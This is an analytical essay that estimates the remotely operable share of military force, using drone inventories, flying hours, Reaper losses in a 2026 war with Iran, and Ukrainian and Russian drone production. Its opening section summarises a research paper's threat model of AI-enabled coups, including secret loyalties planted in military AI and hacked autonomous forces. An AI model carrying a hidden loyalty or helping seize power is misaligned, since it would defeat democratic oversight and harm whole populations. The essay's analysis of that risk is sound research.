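# How much military and police force can be operated remotely

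## What counts as remotely operable force, and why does its share matter?

Every state has coercive capacity, meaning the people and equipment with which it can kill, arrest, guard, block or threaten. Most of that capacity needs people at the point of use, in cockpits and armoured vehicles, on ships, in infantry platoons and in patrol cars. A smaller part can be operated remotely, from a trench a few kilometres from the target or a control room on another continent, and some of its machines continue without human control after a crew launches them. Gertler (2012), in *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems*, dates American research on pilotless aircraft to 1917. Remotely flown aircraft that can fire a missile and return came much later. The US Air Force first launched a Hellfire missile from a Predator drone in February 2001, according to Hoehn, Sayler and DeVine (2022), in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*.

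The size of this smaller part now matters in a dispute about AI and political power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar published by Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, argues that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, even an established democracy. A coup today needs soldiers, so plotters must persuade people to take part. In mature democracies, soldiers tend to stay loyal to the institutions and to expect the same of their colleagues. Machines that fully replace soldiers would remove that check.

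The paper describes four ways military AI could serve a coup. A head of state could press for systems that obey one person. A developer could hide a secret loyalty in systems that the armed forces later buy. An attacker with far better cyber tools than anyone else could hack the systems. A group could also secretly build a robot force of its own. The first three depend on the armed forces having already deployed such systems.

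The paper puts the present risk much lower. In its assessment, which dates from April 2025, current systems are neither autonomous enough nor widely enough deployed for hacking to enable a coup. It gives no figure for that assessment. The rest of its hacking scenario depends on when this changes. One can try to count how many weapons are deployed, but a count helps only a little in judging whether they are autonomous enough, which depends on what each machine can do when nobody steers it.

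The remotely operable share also leaves out part of the hacking threat. In the hacking scenario, an attacker seizes some systems and disables others, but the share counts only the force the attacker could seize. It excludes the crewed jets and warships that the attacker might ground or blind, and Forethought notes that today's armed forces are already vulnerable to cyberattack. A separate question is how large a share a plotter would need, given that some past coups succeeded with a few battalions.

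### A fraction and its unit

The remotely operable share of force is a fraction, and it means little without a defined numerator, denominator and unit. The numerator is the force that needs no one on board or at the place where it takes effect. The denominator is a stated total, such as one country's military aircraft or the world's police officers. The unit can be machines, people, money or strikes.

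The remotely operable share of a force can differ several-fold depending on the unit used to measure it. Gertler found that 41% of US military aircraft were uncrewed around 2010, up from 5% in 2005. Yet uncrewed aircraft received only 8% of the money for buying military aircraft. Most of the difference comes from the Raven, a light reconnaissance drone that a soldier launches by hand, which made up 5,346 of the 7,454 uncrewed aircraft in the inventory. The money figure excluded small drones, so the two percentages cover different sets of uncrewed aircraft.

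Neither of them measures force. Gertler's inventory lists 54 Reapers, 161 Predators and 26 aircraft of the Gray Eagle family with a strike role. Those 241 aircraft were about 3% of the uncrewed fleet and a little over 1% of all US military aircraft, and not every Predator carried weapons. The 41% is therefore about thirty times the share of US military aircraft that could fire with nobody aboard.

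Purchase figures are also easy to misread, because a drone "system" usually meant three to six aircraft with a ground control station and support equipment. An order for ten systems could therefore mean anything from 30 to 60 aircraft. For the smallest drones, Hoehn and colleagues note, one aircraft typically comes with one control unit, so the number of systems matches the number of aircraft.

### Five classes of control

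Weapons fall into five classes according to where the person using them has to be, from fully crewed to autonomous after launch.

The F-16, a fully crewed fighter, needs little more than the pilot in its cockpit to stay in the air. If it loses contact with the ground, it will probably keep flying, whereas most drones when Gertler was writing would not have.

Some crewed vehicles have weapons that are operated remotely. A soldier inside an armoured vehicle can use a screen and a hand control to aim and fire a machine gun on the roof while staying behind armour. The vehicle still counts as crewed, because the soldier is only a metre or two from the gun and the vehicle cannot move without its crew.

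Other weapons have an operator who is nearby but not on board. An example from the war in Ukraine is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small, cheap aircraft that its pilot steers by video from its camera. Most have a range well under 20 miles, according to Sandboxx's *Not all drones are created equal*, so a commander needs pilots or relay equipment within that distance of the target.

A long-range network removes that limit. A pilot in another country can fly the Gray Eagle, a drone that carries up to four Hellfire missiles. It can operate 2,500 nautical miles away over a satellite link, according to the U.S. Army's *MQ-1C Gray Eagle Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS)*.

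Finally, some weapons are autonomous after launch, at least in a loose sense. Iran's Shahed-136, in its basic form, flies to coordinates that its crew loaded beforehand and explodes there. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems* reports that a handbook released in July 2026 by the US military's counter-drone task force separates automation, the handling of routine and repetitive tasks, from autonomy, which depends on context and on limits such as the rules of engagement. By that standard the basic Shahed is automated. It belongs in this class because nobody has to steer it, but it can do far less than the machines in Forethought's scenarios, which can do everything a soldier does. A large number of Shaheds would therefore be poor evidence that robots can now replace soldiers.

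The remotely operable share includes weapons operated from nearby, weapons operated over a long-range network, and weapons that are autonomous after launch. A stricter version counts only network-directable force, which can take commands from a distant control centre. This version is more relevant to the hacking argument, because an intruder in a military network gains little from an FPV drone that is stored in a crate and can be flown only with one soldier's handheld controller.

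A few aircraft can switch between crewed and uncrewed from one flight to the next. The US Air Force has developed the B-21 Raider bomber as an optionally crewed aircraft, according to Hoehn and colleagues. Such an aircraft counts as crewed for as long as its owner flies it with a crew, even if it is designed to fly without one.

The same classes apply on land and at sea. The task force's handbook defines a drone as any system that operates with nobody on board, whether in the air, on the ground, on or under water, or in space.

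### Size groups and kinds of armed drone

The United States usually sorts military drone aircraft into five size groups, which the Pentagon adopted in 2008 to replace an older three-class scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), written for members of Congress, explains that the Pentagon chose the dividing lines partly to fit military drones into civilian airspace. For example, the 55-pound limit of Group 2 is also the civil regulator's limit for a small drone. The values below come from the U.S. Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023), a field manual on defending against drones.

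| Group | Take-off weight | Usual altitude | Speed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 20 lb (9 kg) | below 1,200 ft | under 100 knots | Raven, DJI Mavic |
| 2 | 21–55 lb (25 kg) | below 3,500 ft | 101–250 knots | ScanEagle |
| 3 | 56–1,320 lb (600 kg) | below 18,000 ft | 101–250 knots | Shadow, Shahed |
| 4 | over 1,320 lb | below 18,000 ft | any | Gray Eagle, Predator |
| 5 | over 1,320 lb | above 18,000 ft | any | Reaper, Global Hawk, Wing Loong II |

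Larger drones generally have a longer range. The 2026 handbook, which uses its own three rough classes, lists an effective range of one to ten miles and an endurance of 15 to 40 minutes for small drones, compared with more than 1,000 miles and 24 to 30 hours for drones like the Reaper. Heavier aircraft are therefore more likely to be controlled over a long-range network, and lighter ones by a pilot nearby.

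The U.S. Army manual warns that the boundaries between the groups are not exact. It puts the Reaper in Group 5, while the civil regulator's manual, FAA's *Section 3. Large UAS (MGOW 55 Pounds or More)*, puts it in Group 4. This disagreement doesn't affect a count of large drones, since both groups start at 1,320 pounds. A more serious weakness is that the groups don't show whether an aircraft is armed. The Reaper, which drops bombs, shares a group with the Global Hawk, which only does surveillance. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service complain that the scheme also ignores automation, and that Group 3 is too broad because it runs from aircraft a little heavier than a suitcase to ones of more than half a tonne. NATO uses three classes instead, so allied inventories don't match American ones.

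A "large armed drone" weighs more than about 600 kilograms, which puts it in Group 4 or 5, and carries weapons that it can release before it flies home. The Reaper is the standard example. Because the aircraft comes back, an air force can list it in its inventory, much as it does its fighters.

A loitering munition is itself the weapon. It circles over an area while its controller watches through its cameras and decides what to hit and when, then it dives and destroys itself. It can fly for dozens of minutes to hours, according to Hoehn and colleagues. The Pentagon also uses the term "one-way attack" drone but has apparently not published a definition. The Congressional Research Service treats the two terms as equivalent, although it notes that some one-way attack drones let an operator choose among targets and others are preprogrammed to hit a specific one. A drone loiters only if it can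 wait and choose a target, which the basic Shahed cannot do.

The term "FPV drone" refers to how the pilot sees, not to whether the drone can be reused or can loiter. An FPV drone may drop a grenade and return, or it may carry an explosive charge into a vehicle, in which case some counts include it as a loitering munition. Because the three terms overlap, anyone who adds totals from different sources may count the same drone twice.

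Official definitions also make remotely operable force harder to count. The War Zone's *Pentagon Just Made A Massive, Long Overdue Shift To Arm Its Troops* reports that a Pentagon memorandum now treats Group 1 and 2 drones as consumables, more like munitions than aeroplanes. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Update to Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Policy* excludes drones that the service has designated as weapons systems from its term for small drones. A count of "small drones" based on that definition could omit the ones that apply force.

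### Missiles and surveillance drones

Standard definitions of a drone mostly exclude cruise missiles, although these would count as remote if the only test were having no one on board. A cruise missile steers itself and can fly for hundreds of kilometres. The Pentagon definition that Gertler quoted in 2012 explicitly excluded cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and artillery shells. NATO's definition also excludes cruise missiles, according to *The Differences Between Unmanned Aircraft, Drones, Cruise Missiles and Hypersonic Vehicles* (Schmidt and Haider, 2021). The newer Pentagon definition, as the Congressional Research Service quotes it, covers any aircraft that carries no human operator and can fly with or without remote control. It does not mention missiles, but none of the examples in the Army manual's five groups is a missile.

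Shells and ballistic missiles are excluded because they are not aircraft. International civil aviation rules define an aircraft as a machine that draws support from the air, which a projectile that gets one push and then follows a ballistic path does not do. A cruise missile has wings and an engine and meets the definition, so it is excluded only by stipulation. Schmidt and Haider, both NATO officers, acknowledge this and think the distinction between drones and ordnance has lost most of its use, because a drone can now serve as the ordnance.

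The share still doesn't count missiles separately, because a missile needs a launcher, and the launcher is usually a bomber, ship, submarine or truck with people in it. Anyone who wants to fire the missile needs those people to cooperate. It therefore makes sense to class a missile with its launcher, as a shell is classed with its gun. A Hellfire on a Gray Eagle counts with the Gray Eagle as remotely operated, and a cruise missile on a destroyer counts as part of a crewed ship.

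This reasoning would also exclude the Shahed, which soldiers set up and launch on the ground. By convention, the share still includes one-way attack drones, as weapons that are autonomous after launch, because armed forces and most analysts list them among drones. They need a separate subtotal so that readers who regard them as cheap cruise missiles can subtract them.

Surveillance drones raise the opposite difficulty, since they are clearly operated remotely but apply no force. The U.S. Army manual lists six missions for drones, with watching an area, correcting artillery fire and delivering weapons as separate entries. When a Raven's camera helps direct shells onto a trench, the force still comes from a gun and its crew. A count of uncrewed aircraft should therefore include surveillance drones, but the numerator for remotely operable force should not. An aircraft that can both watch and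 strike, such as the Reaper, counts as armed even when it is only watching.

A share restricted to armed machines will understate how much coercion a state can exercise from a distance, because coercive capacity includes threats, and unarmed machines can also threaten people. The manual's six missions also include psychological warfare, because people who expect an attack to follow may panic at the mere presence of a drone. A crowd on the ground can rarely tell whether the machine overhead carries a missile or only a camera.

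## How many military aircraft fly without a crew on board?

The world's armed forces had 52,231 aircraft in active use in October 2025, and probably all of them need a crew on board. The total comes from FlightGlobal's 2026 directory, which covers 161 countries. FlightGlobal, an aviation news publisher, counts military fleets every year with data from Cirium, an analytics company. The United States has the most aircraft, 13,033, or a quarter of the total. Russia has 4,237 and China 3,529.

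Many of these aircraft never fire a weapon. FlightGlobal's *World Air Forces 2020* (2019) classed 27% of the world total as fighters, bombers and other combat aircraft, and another 22% as trainers. The largest group, at 38%, was "combat helicopters", which included ordinary troop carriers such as the Black Hawk. The total used to calculate drones' share of "military aircraft" therefore includes many trainers and transport helicopters.

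FlightGlobal's entries for individual air forces suggest that it leaves out drones, although its list of exclusions doesn't mention them. That list names stored aircraft, VIP transports, firefighting planes and aerobatic display teams. The American pages of the 2020 edition list 26 U-2 spy planes, which carry a pilot, but no Global Hawks, the large drones that do similar work, and no Reaper or Gray Eagle drones.

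The 2026 edition seems to follow the same rule. *Every Special Mission Aircraft the US Air Force Flies*, on the enthusiasts' website World War Wings, cites the edition's figure of 167 special mission aircraft, a category for surveillance, radar and rescue planes. The Air Force owned 165 Reapers at about that time, and counting them would leave only two other aircraft in the category, so the figure can't include them. FlightGlobal could have counted them as combat aircraft instead, but a change of rule would probably have raised the American total, which has hardly changed from 13,266 in the 2020 edition.

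Calculating the share of drones from these totals therefore requires adding the drones to the denominator as well as the numerator. For large drones, this changes the share only slightly because there are so few of them.

### Large drones worldwide

Oliver Wyman, a consultancy that forecasts the market for maintaining military aircraft, publishes a count that does include drones. Oliver Wyman's *How Cutting-Edge Tech Pushes Up Military Aircraft MRO Spend* puts the active military fleet at just over 45,400 aircraft on 1 January 2025 and the number of drones at 1,400, which is about 3%. (MRO stands for maintenance, repair and overhaul.)

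The firm's next edition, *Global Military Aircraft Fleet And Sustainment Outlook* by Berenson, Ferguson and Hayes, is clearer about coverage. It counts drones only if their take-off weight is above about 600 kilograms, since these need maintenance much as crewed aircraft do. Its fleet figures leave out China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The earlier edition very probably leaves them out too, because its total is about 7,000 below FlightGlobal's for the same period.

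Without Russia, China and North Korea, FlightGlobal's 2026 total is about 43,600 aircraft, using its figure of 861 for North Korea from a year earlier. Oliver Wyman's total for the start of 2026, reported by Berenson and colleagues, is 44,700. The gap is about 1,100, or slightly more if Iran's aircraft are also removed from FlightGlobal's total. That is about what one would expect if Oliver Wyman counts large drones and FlightGlobal doesn't, though the match could be partly luck because the firms may define an active aircraft differently.

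The 3% figure is too high as an estimate of armed drones, because it counts all drones above a certain weight, including unarmed surveillance aircraft such as the Global Hawk. It could also be too low for the whole world, because it omits four countries, including China. If those four countries owned another 1,400 large drones between them, as many as all other countries combined, large drones would still make up only about 5% of the world's military aircraft.

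The US Air Force's Reapers were the largest fleet within Oliver Wyman's total of 1,400 for which a firm figure exists. The service had 231 in October 2024, about a sixth of the total, according to Trevithick and Altman's *USAF Scrambling To Buy What Few MQ-9 Reapers It Can Find* (2026). The Marine Corps had another 18 a year later, with two more on the way, according to Naval Aviation News' *Marine Corps Receives Final MQ-9A Reaper, Concluding Rapid Delivery Effort* (2025).

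That leaves about 1,150 aircraft, including the US Army's Gray Eagles and the fleets of Turkey, Israel and the Gulf states, all of which fly large armed drones. Oliver Wyman's summary does not divide the figure by country or separate armed from unarmed types. It also omits China's own fleet, although China makes and exports the Wing Loong II. Countries order these aircraft in smaller numbers than small drones. *US lost roughly 25% of its MQ-9 Reaper drones in Iran war* (Waje, 2026) reports that India has agreed to buy 31 Reapers. That order would add about 2% to the 1,400.

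### The Reaper beside a crewed fighter

A Reaper can stay in the air for 27 hours, or 34 in its extended-range form, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*. It cruises at 230 miles an hour on a single propeller engine and weighs at most 10,500 pounds at take-off. It can carry up to eight Hellfire missiles, or a mix of Hellfires and guided bombs. A pilot and a sensor operator fly it from a ground station.

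An F-16 cruises at more than twice that speed, can briefly exceed twice the speed of sound, and carries several times the weight of weapons. But it has to land after a few hours unless a tanker refuels it, and its pilot tires. Task & Purpose, a military news site, quotes a cost of $5,000 to $40,000 an hour to fly a fighter, on top of the trouble of arranging tankers.

The two aircraft also differ in which targets they can attack. All the Reaper weapons the magazine lists are for hitting ground targets. Drones of this family have almost no record against other aircraft. Gertler cites a report from March 2003 that a Predator had fired a Stinger missile at an Iraqi MiG before the MiG shot the drone down. The Reaper's main job is to find and kill targets in what the magazine calls "permissive environments", meaning airspace where the enemy has little that can bring down a slow aircraft.

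The Reaper is a poor substitute for a fighter in a war between states, but a better one for a government using force against its own people, who seldom have air defences. It could watch one street for a day and strike at any time. Crewed fighters could still shoot it down easily if their pilots stayed loyal to someone other than the government.

### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel began their war with Iran, which the US calls Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. Task & Purpose reports that MQ-9 Reapers struck Iranian aircraft, drones and missile launchers, and may have circled overhead while rescuers recovered a downed F-15E pilot. The US Air Force's chief of staff, General Kenneth Wilsbach, told a congressional committee on 20 May that "no other platform is even close to the MQ-9", according to Air Force Times.

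Wilsbach gave no figure for this, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published the Reaper's share of the strikes. His praise is still some evidence, because it fit poorly with the budget he had come to defend, in which most of the money for new aircraft goes to crewed fighters. One congressman told him that his budget "doesn't follow that passion". But the praise may not be only about strikes. Reapers also carry cameras and radar, and a commander might value them as much for finding targets as for hitting them.

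The losses are better documented. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 42 American aircraft lost or damaged by 13 May. The Pentagon had published no full account, so the analysts compiled the list from official statements and news reports.

| Aircraft | Crew on board | Destroyed | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper, armed drone | no | 24 | 0 |
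| MQ-4C Triton, surveillance drone | no | 1 | 0 |
| F-15E fighter | yes | 4 | 0 |
| MC-130J special operations transport | yes | 2 | 0 |
| A-10 attack aircraft | yes | 1 | 0 |
| KC-135 tanker | yes | 1 | 6 |
| F-35A fighter | yes | 0 | 1 |
| E-3 radar aircraft | yes | 0 | 1 |
| HH-60W rescue helicopter | yes | 0 | 1 |

Drones account for 25 of the 33 aircraft destroyed. Enemy fire over Iran brought down only two of the eight crewed aircraft, an F-15E and an A-10. Friendly fire brought down the other three F-15Es over Kuwait. American forces blew up two MC-130Js that had gotten stuck on the ground in Iran, and a tanker crashed after an incident in friendly airspace, killing all six of its crew.

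The 25 is a poor measure of how much of the fighting drones did. A Reaper is slow and easy to hit, and a commander who loses one doesn't have to send a rescue party, and both facts push the number up. Urban (2026), in *America's Drone Fleet*, sees the April rescue of the F-15 pilot, in which several aircraft were lost, as something of a turning point that moved the Americans away from flights in which Iran might capture an airman and towards uncrewed systems and long-range weapons.

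Sources give different counts of the Reapers destroyed in the war, but the counts are consistent when put in date order. A news report of 9 April put the losses at 24. On 13 May an Air Force general told Congress that the fleet had shrunk to 135, which is 30 fewer than the 165 listed in official budget documents for the previous October. Trevithick and Altman cite a report of "nearly 30" lost over Iran, so the count of 24 was out of date by mid-May.

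By mid-August, losses had reached at least 45 drones, or about a quarter of the fleet. Pandey, in *US Lost 45 MQ-9 Reaper Drones In War*, attributes the number to unnamed officials who spoke to the Washington Post and puts the cost at $1.3 billion. Waje reports that some of the drones went down because of communication failures. If 45 is a quarter, the fleet had about 180 aircraft before the war, close to the combined total of the Air Force's 165 and the Marine Corps' 20. If every lost aircraft belonged to the Air Force, it would now have about 120, before any replacements. Urban gives "something like 45" for Yemen and southern Iran together, so the total may include some aircraft lost to the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen.

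The war explains only part of the decline. The Air Force's fleet fell from 231 in October 2024 to 165 in October 2025, before Epic Fury began. The service was retiring its most heavily used airframes and had lost others over Yemen. Estimates of those losses range from at least seven in 2025 (Air & Space Forces Magazine) to dozens (Trevithick and Altman).

Replacing the aircraft is difficult. General Atomics, the manufacturer, shut the production line for this model in 2025 and has fewer than ten left to sell. The Air Force's storage yard in Arizona holds none. Air Force Times points out that the fleet of 135 was already below the service's long-standing minimum of 189. It was also below the 140 the service had planned to keep until 2035.

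### The Reaper's share of American air power

The 135 Reapers in May 2026 equal about 1% of the 13,033 aircraft in FlightGlobal's American total. Adding the Marine Corps' 20 would raise that to 1.2%. The total includes every Army helicopter and Navy trainer, so the percentage would be higher with a narrower count.

The Air Force planned to have 4,601 aircraft of its own in the 2026 financial year, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the Reapers equal about 3% of that total. The plan includes 1,734 fighters and attack aircraft and 140 bombers. The table has no separate row for drones, so the 1,734 may or may not include the Reapers, but either way they make up about 7% of strike aircraft.

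Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Almanac 2026* (2026) reports that the Air Force has fewer fighters assigned to primary missions than the 1,145 that Congress requires by law. Measured against those fighters alone, Reapers would make up about 11%, but this overstates their share because it compares the whole Reaper fleet with only part of the fighter fleet.

A Reaper and a fighter count equally in these percentages, although the fighter carries far more. 135 Reapers could carry at most 1,080 Hellfire missiles. These could kill many people, but each missile is small and destroys a vehicle or part of a building. The Air Force also could never launch the whole fleet at once, because some aircraft are always in maintenance or training.

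### How the same country reached 41%

Gertler's figure of 41% for around 2010 is far higher than any of these, mostly because it counts hand-launched Ravens alongside full-sized aircraft.

Gertler took the number of crewed aircraft from *The Military Balance*, a yearly inventory of the world's armed forces, and the number of drones, 7,454, from a Pentagon briefing of December 2010. Besides the 5,346 Ravens, the drones included 916 Wasps, which are hand-launched reconnaissance drones eight inches long with a combat radius of five nautical miles. The two types made up 84% of the uncrewed fleet, and neither carries a weapon. Each Wasp counted as one aircraft, as did each Global Hawk, which is the size of a business jet and has a combat radius of 5,400 nautical miles.

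A note beneath the inventory states that it omits small and micro drones, but the inventory includes the Raven and the Wasp, and Gertler elsewhere calls the Wasp a micro drone. The rows also add up to 7,474, which is 20 more than the stated total. Neither error changes the result much, but the note could lead a hurried reader to think that the 41% refers to large aircraft.

If 7,454 drones, including small ones, were 41% of the total, the armed forces had about 18,200 aircraft, of which about 10,700 carried a crew.

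| Drones counted | Number | Share of all 18,200 aircraft | Share of crewed aircraft plus these drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 7,454 | 41% | 41% |
| All except Ravens and Wasps | 1,192 | 6.6% | 10% |
| Predators, Reapers and Gray Eagles | 241 | 1.3% | 2.2% |

The last two columns use different denominators. The third column excludes Ravens and Wasps from the numerator but still counts them in the total. The fourth excludes them from both, which makes it the fairer comparison for anyone who thinks a Raven isn't an aircraft in the relevant sense. Removing them from the total raises the share of armed drones from 1.3% to 2.2%.

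Gertler attributes the steep growth in the uncrewed share after 2005 to both a surge in drone production and cuts in the crewed fleet. Retiring crewed aircraft raises the uncrewed share even if a service adds no drones.

The armed aircraft could not all fly at once, because the 215 Predators and Reapers shared 61 ground control stations. If each station handled one aircraft at a time, more than two-thirds of the fleet had to be on the ground at any moment. That limit has since loosened, because one operator can now control up to three Reapers.

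### The Army's 90%

In 2025, General James Rainey of the US Army told reporters that "about 90% of the things we're flying have humans in them" and that he hoped to reverse the proportion over the next several years. The remark appears in Briefly's *What the US Army is flying is around 90% crewed, 10% drone*, a digest of a Business Insider report.

Rainey did not define "things we're flying". The 2020 FlightGlobal directory lists about 4,400 crewed aircraft for the Army, nearly all of them helicopters. If those are nine-tenths of what the Army flies, the other tenth is about 490 drones. A Raven fleet similar in size to the one in Gertler's inventory, most of it probably the Army's, would alone have outnumbered the crewed aircraft. Rainey must therefore have been leaving out the smallest drones or counting flights or hours instead of aircraft.

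His 10% matches the row in the table above that excludes Ravens and Wasps. This is probably a coincidence, since one figure covers the Army in 2025 and the other covers all the services around 2010. Still, the match suggests 10% is reasonable for a count that leaves out hand-launched drones but includes medium-sized unarmed ones.

Rainey's remark also helps set an upper limit on the number of large armed drones the US military has. The Army still flies the Gray Eagle and may have lost one over Iran this year. US Central Command reported the loss of an "MQ-1", which can mean either the retired Predator or the Gray Eagle, and Trevithick and Altman think it was more likely a Gray Eagle. If all of the Army's roughly 490 drones were Gray Eagles, which is certainly too many, adding them to the Air Force's and Marine Corps' Reapers would give about 645 aircraft, or just under 5% of all American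 military aircraft. The true share is between that and the 1.2% that Reapers alone make up.

### Shares by flying hours

Large drones fly 9% of all military flying hours, according to Oliver Wyman, which expects their share to reach 15% by 2035. They make up only about 3% of the aircraft in its count, so the average large drone flies about three times as many hours as the average crewed aircraft.

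A small number of drones can log many flying hours, largely because each flight can last so long. The U.S. Air Force planned 1.093 million flying hours for 4,903 aircraft in the 2025 financial year, or about 223 hours each. A Reaper could fly that many hours in eight or nine full-length sorties. Because its crew sits on the ground, a fresh pilot can take over mid-flight.

Flight hours don't measure force, though, and they overstate the contribution of slow aircraft. A Reaper needs more than four hours to reach a target 1,000 miles away, while a fighter at its normal cruising speed needs about two, so the drone logs twice the hours for the same journey. An hour of surveillance also counts the same as an hour of bombing, and large drones do a lot of surveillance.

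Drones' share of flying hours can also rise because crewed aircraft fly less. The Air & Space Forces Magazine almanac notes that US Air Force flying hours have fallen to a record low because of ageing aircraft and a shortage of spare parts. If grounded fighters account for most of that fall, drones will have gained part of their share from the drop in crewed flying.

Oliver Wyman's 9%, like its fleet count, almost certainly leaves out China and Russia. The firm does not explain in its summary how it estimated the hours, and it built the forecast to predict spending on repairs. Even so, 9% is the best available indication of how much of the world's military flying is done with nobody on board, at least among aircraft large enough to need a runway and a maintenance crew.

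## How should small drones and loitering munitions be counted?

President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine makes about 10 million drones a year (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). That is about 190 times the number of aircraft in FlightGlobal's directory of the world's air forces. Adding the two numbers would put the uncrewed share of military aircraft above 99%.

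The sum is wrong because it adds a stock to a flow. The directory counts what air forces hold at one moment, while Zelensky's number covers a year of factory output. An F-16 in the 2025 directory will probably still be in the 2026 one, but most of the small drones a Ukrainian brigade receives in between will have exploded, crashed or lost their signal. This makes the drones more like artillery shells, which nobody includes in a count of guns.

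Small drones are still significant. If each of the 10 million flew for seven minutes, together they would fly more hours than the U.S. Air Force planned to fly in the 2025 fiscal year.

Armed forces also buy the two kinds of drone in very different quantities. The Pentagon plans to buy vast numbers of cheap, disposable drones and far fewer expensive uncrewed combat aircraft, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement*. If both kinds were counted together, the expensive aircraft would barely affect the total.

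### The Pentagon's consumables rule

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set the American rule on counting small drones in a memorandum signed on 10 July 2025, reproduced in full in the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025). The memorandum covers drones of up to 55 pounds (Groups 1 and 2) and orders the services to treat them as "consumable commodities, not durable property". Hegseth argues that small drones resemble munitions more than high-end aeroplanes, so they should be cheap and quick to replace. The memorandum also lets colonels and navy captains in command buy and test small drones themselves.

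The rule classes drones below a certain weight as consumables, but weight is a rough guide to whether a unit uses a drone up. The rule covers the Raven, which can land and fly again, and leaves out the heavier Shahed, which flies only once. Hegseth ordered a review of Group 3, which includes the Shahed, because the group covers such a wide range of weights.

The rule also covers the Ravens and Wasps that account for most of Gertler's 41%. If the Pentagon stops listing small drones as property, a future inventory could show far fewer drones even while units have more than ever.

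Two other provisions of the memorandum make it harder to direct small drones from one centre. Drones that a colonel approves must stay on closed networks, cut off from the Pentagon's own. The memorandum also exempts small drones from a NATO standard that lets different armed forces control the same drone over the same link (Defense One, 2025).

The US Marine Corps, by contrast, wants drones to be "just like a rifle, a mortar, a machine gun", a Marine colonel says in Shephard's *US Marine Corps aims to make drones as commonplace as rifles*. This comparison describes how widely the Corps wants to issue drones, but it is a poor guide to counting them, since a Marine can fire the same rifle for years.

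### Capacity, orders and deliveries

Counts of Ukraine's FPV drones differ widely depending on whether they measure production capacity, orders or deliveries. As of January 2026, Ukraine's factories could make more than 8 million a year, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). But Particle.news' *Ukraine Reports 3 Million FPV Drones Supplied to Its Armed Forces* (2025) reports that the armed forces received only about 3 million in 2025, including 2.4 million from the state's Defence Procurement Agency. By the end of July 2025, the agency had signed contracts for over 2 million FPV drones for that year and delivered about 1 million, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence has supplied 1 million FPV drones* (2025).

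Ukraine set aside around €30 billion to buy 9 million drones in 2026, according to *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026). That averages about €3,300 each, while an interceptor drone, which rams other drones, can cost under $2,000. The 9 million therefore probably include some much more expensive aircraft.

*Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that by October the agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, and that deliveries were almost 3.7 times as large. The headline is wrong to call this a 370% jump in production, because the ministry was describing deliveries, which rose by almost 270%.

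The agency delivered about 1 million FPV drones in the first seven months of 2025 and 1.4 million in the last five, which suggests about 1.6 million by the end of September. Multiplying by the ratio of 3.7 gives roughly 5.8 million for the first nine months of 2026, or 7.7 million a year at the same pace. This assumes that FPV deliveries grew as fast as deliveries of all drones.

The result is a little below the 8–9 million FPV drones that Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expects Ukraine to make in 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*. His estimate excludes bombers, fixed-wing drones and interceptors. If Zelensky's 10 million covers every type, FPV drones make up 80–90% of Ukrainian production.

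There seems to be no such total for reconnaissance drones. Ukraine ordered a record number of multicopters in January and February 2026, including Mavic, Autel and Matrice models, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Doubles Multicopter Drone Procurement in Early 2026* (2026). Soldiers use these mostly for reconnaissance, but a Mavic can also drop a grenade, so even a complete list of models would not separate strike drones from the rest. Interceptors should also be counted separately, because although they are weapons, they attack other drones and would be of little use against a crowd or a government building.

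The figures for Russia come from its enemy, Ukraine. Ukraine's General Staff, cited by RBC-Ukraine, said Russia planned to make more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, 3 million more than the year before, which implies about 4 million in 2025. Ukrainian intelligence gave a more exact figure of 7.3 million planned FPV drones, along with 7.8 million warheads for various types of drone. Both figures are for planned production, and the number of drones that reach Russian units could be much lower.

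There appears to be no public figure for military drone production in China, the largest maker of civilian drones. Chinese firms make many of the low-cost models that dominate the world's commercial market, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Mavic, Autel and Matrice drones that Ukraine buys are all Chinese designs, so some Chinese civilian drones already end up at the front.

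American numbers are far smaller. The US Army wants to make 10,000 drones within a year of getting money for its own production scheme, Sky Foundry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems Programs* (2026). Ukraine makes that many in about nine hours at the rate Zelensky gave. The Pentagon doesn't appear to publish a yearly total for small drone deliveries.

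The Army's budget only partly separates reconnaissance drones from attack drones. For 2026 Congress provided $512.8 million for a family of small drones that are mostly for reconnaissance, and $141.1 million for LASSO, a programme to buy loitering munitions. But the small-drone family also includes an FPV system that can carry lethal weapons. Each of these FPV systems contains six aircraft, so counting the systems ordered would again understate the number of drones.

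| Country | Yearly capacity | Orders or plans | Made or delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | over 8 million FPV drones | 9 million drones of all types in 2026 | about 3 million FPV drones delivered in 2025; 8–9 million made in 2026 (Firsov's estimate) |
| Russia | no figure | over 7 million FPV drones in 2026 | about 4 million FPV drones made in 2025 (implied by Ukraine's General Staff) |
| China | no figure | no figure | no figure |
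| United States | no figure | 10,000 from Sky Foundry in its first funded year | no yearly total |

### How many drones exist at one moment

The average number of drones an army has in stock equals the rate at which it receives them multiplied by the average time each one waits before a soldier uses it. This is an application of Little's law, from queueing theory. If an army receives 4 million drones a year, or about 10,960 a day, and each waits two weeks, the army has about 153,000 in stock at any moment.

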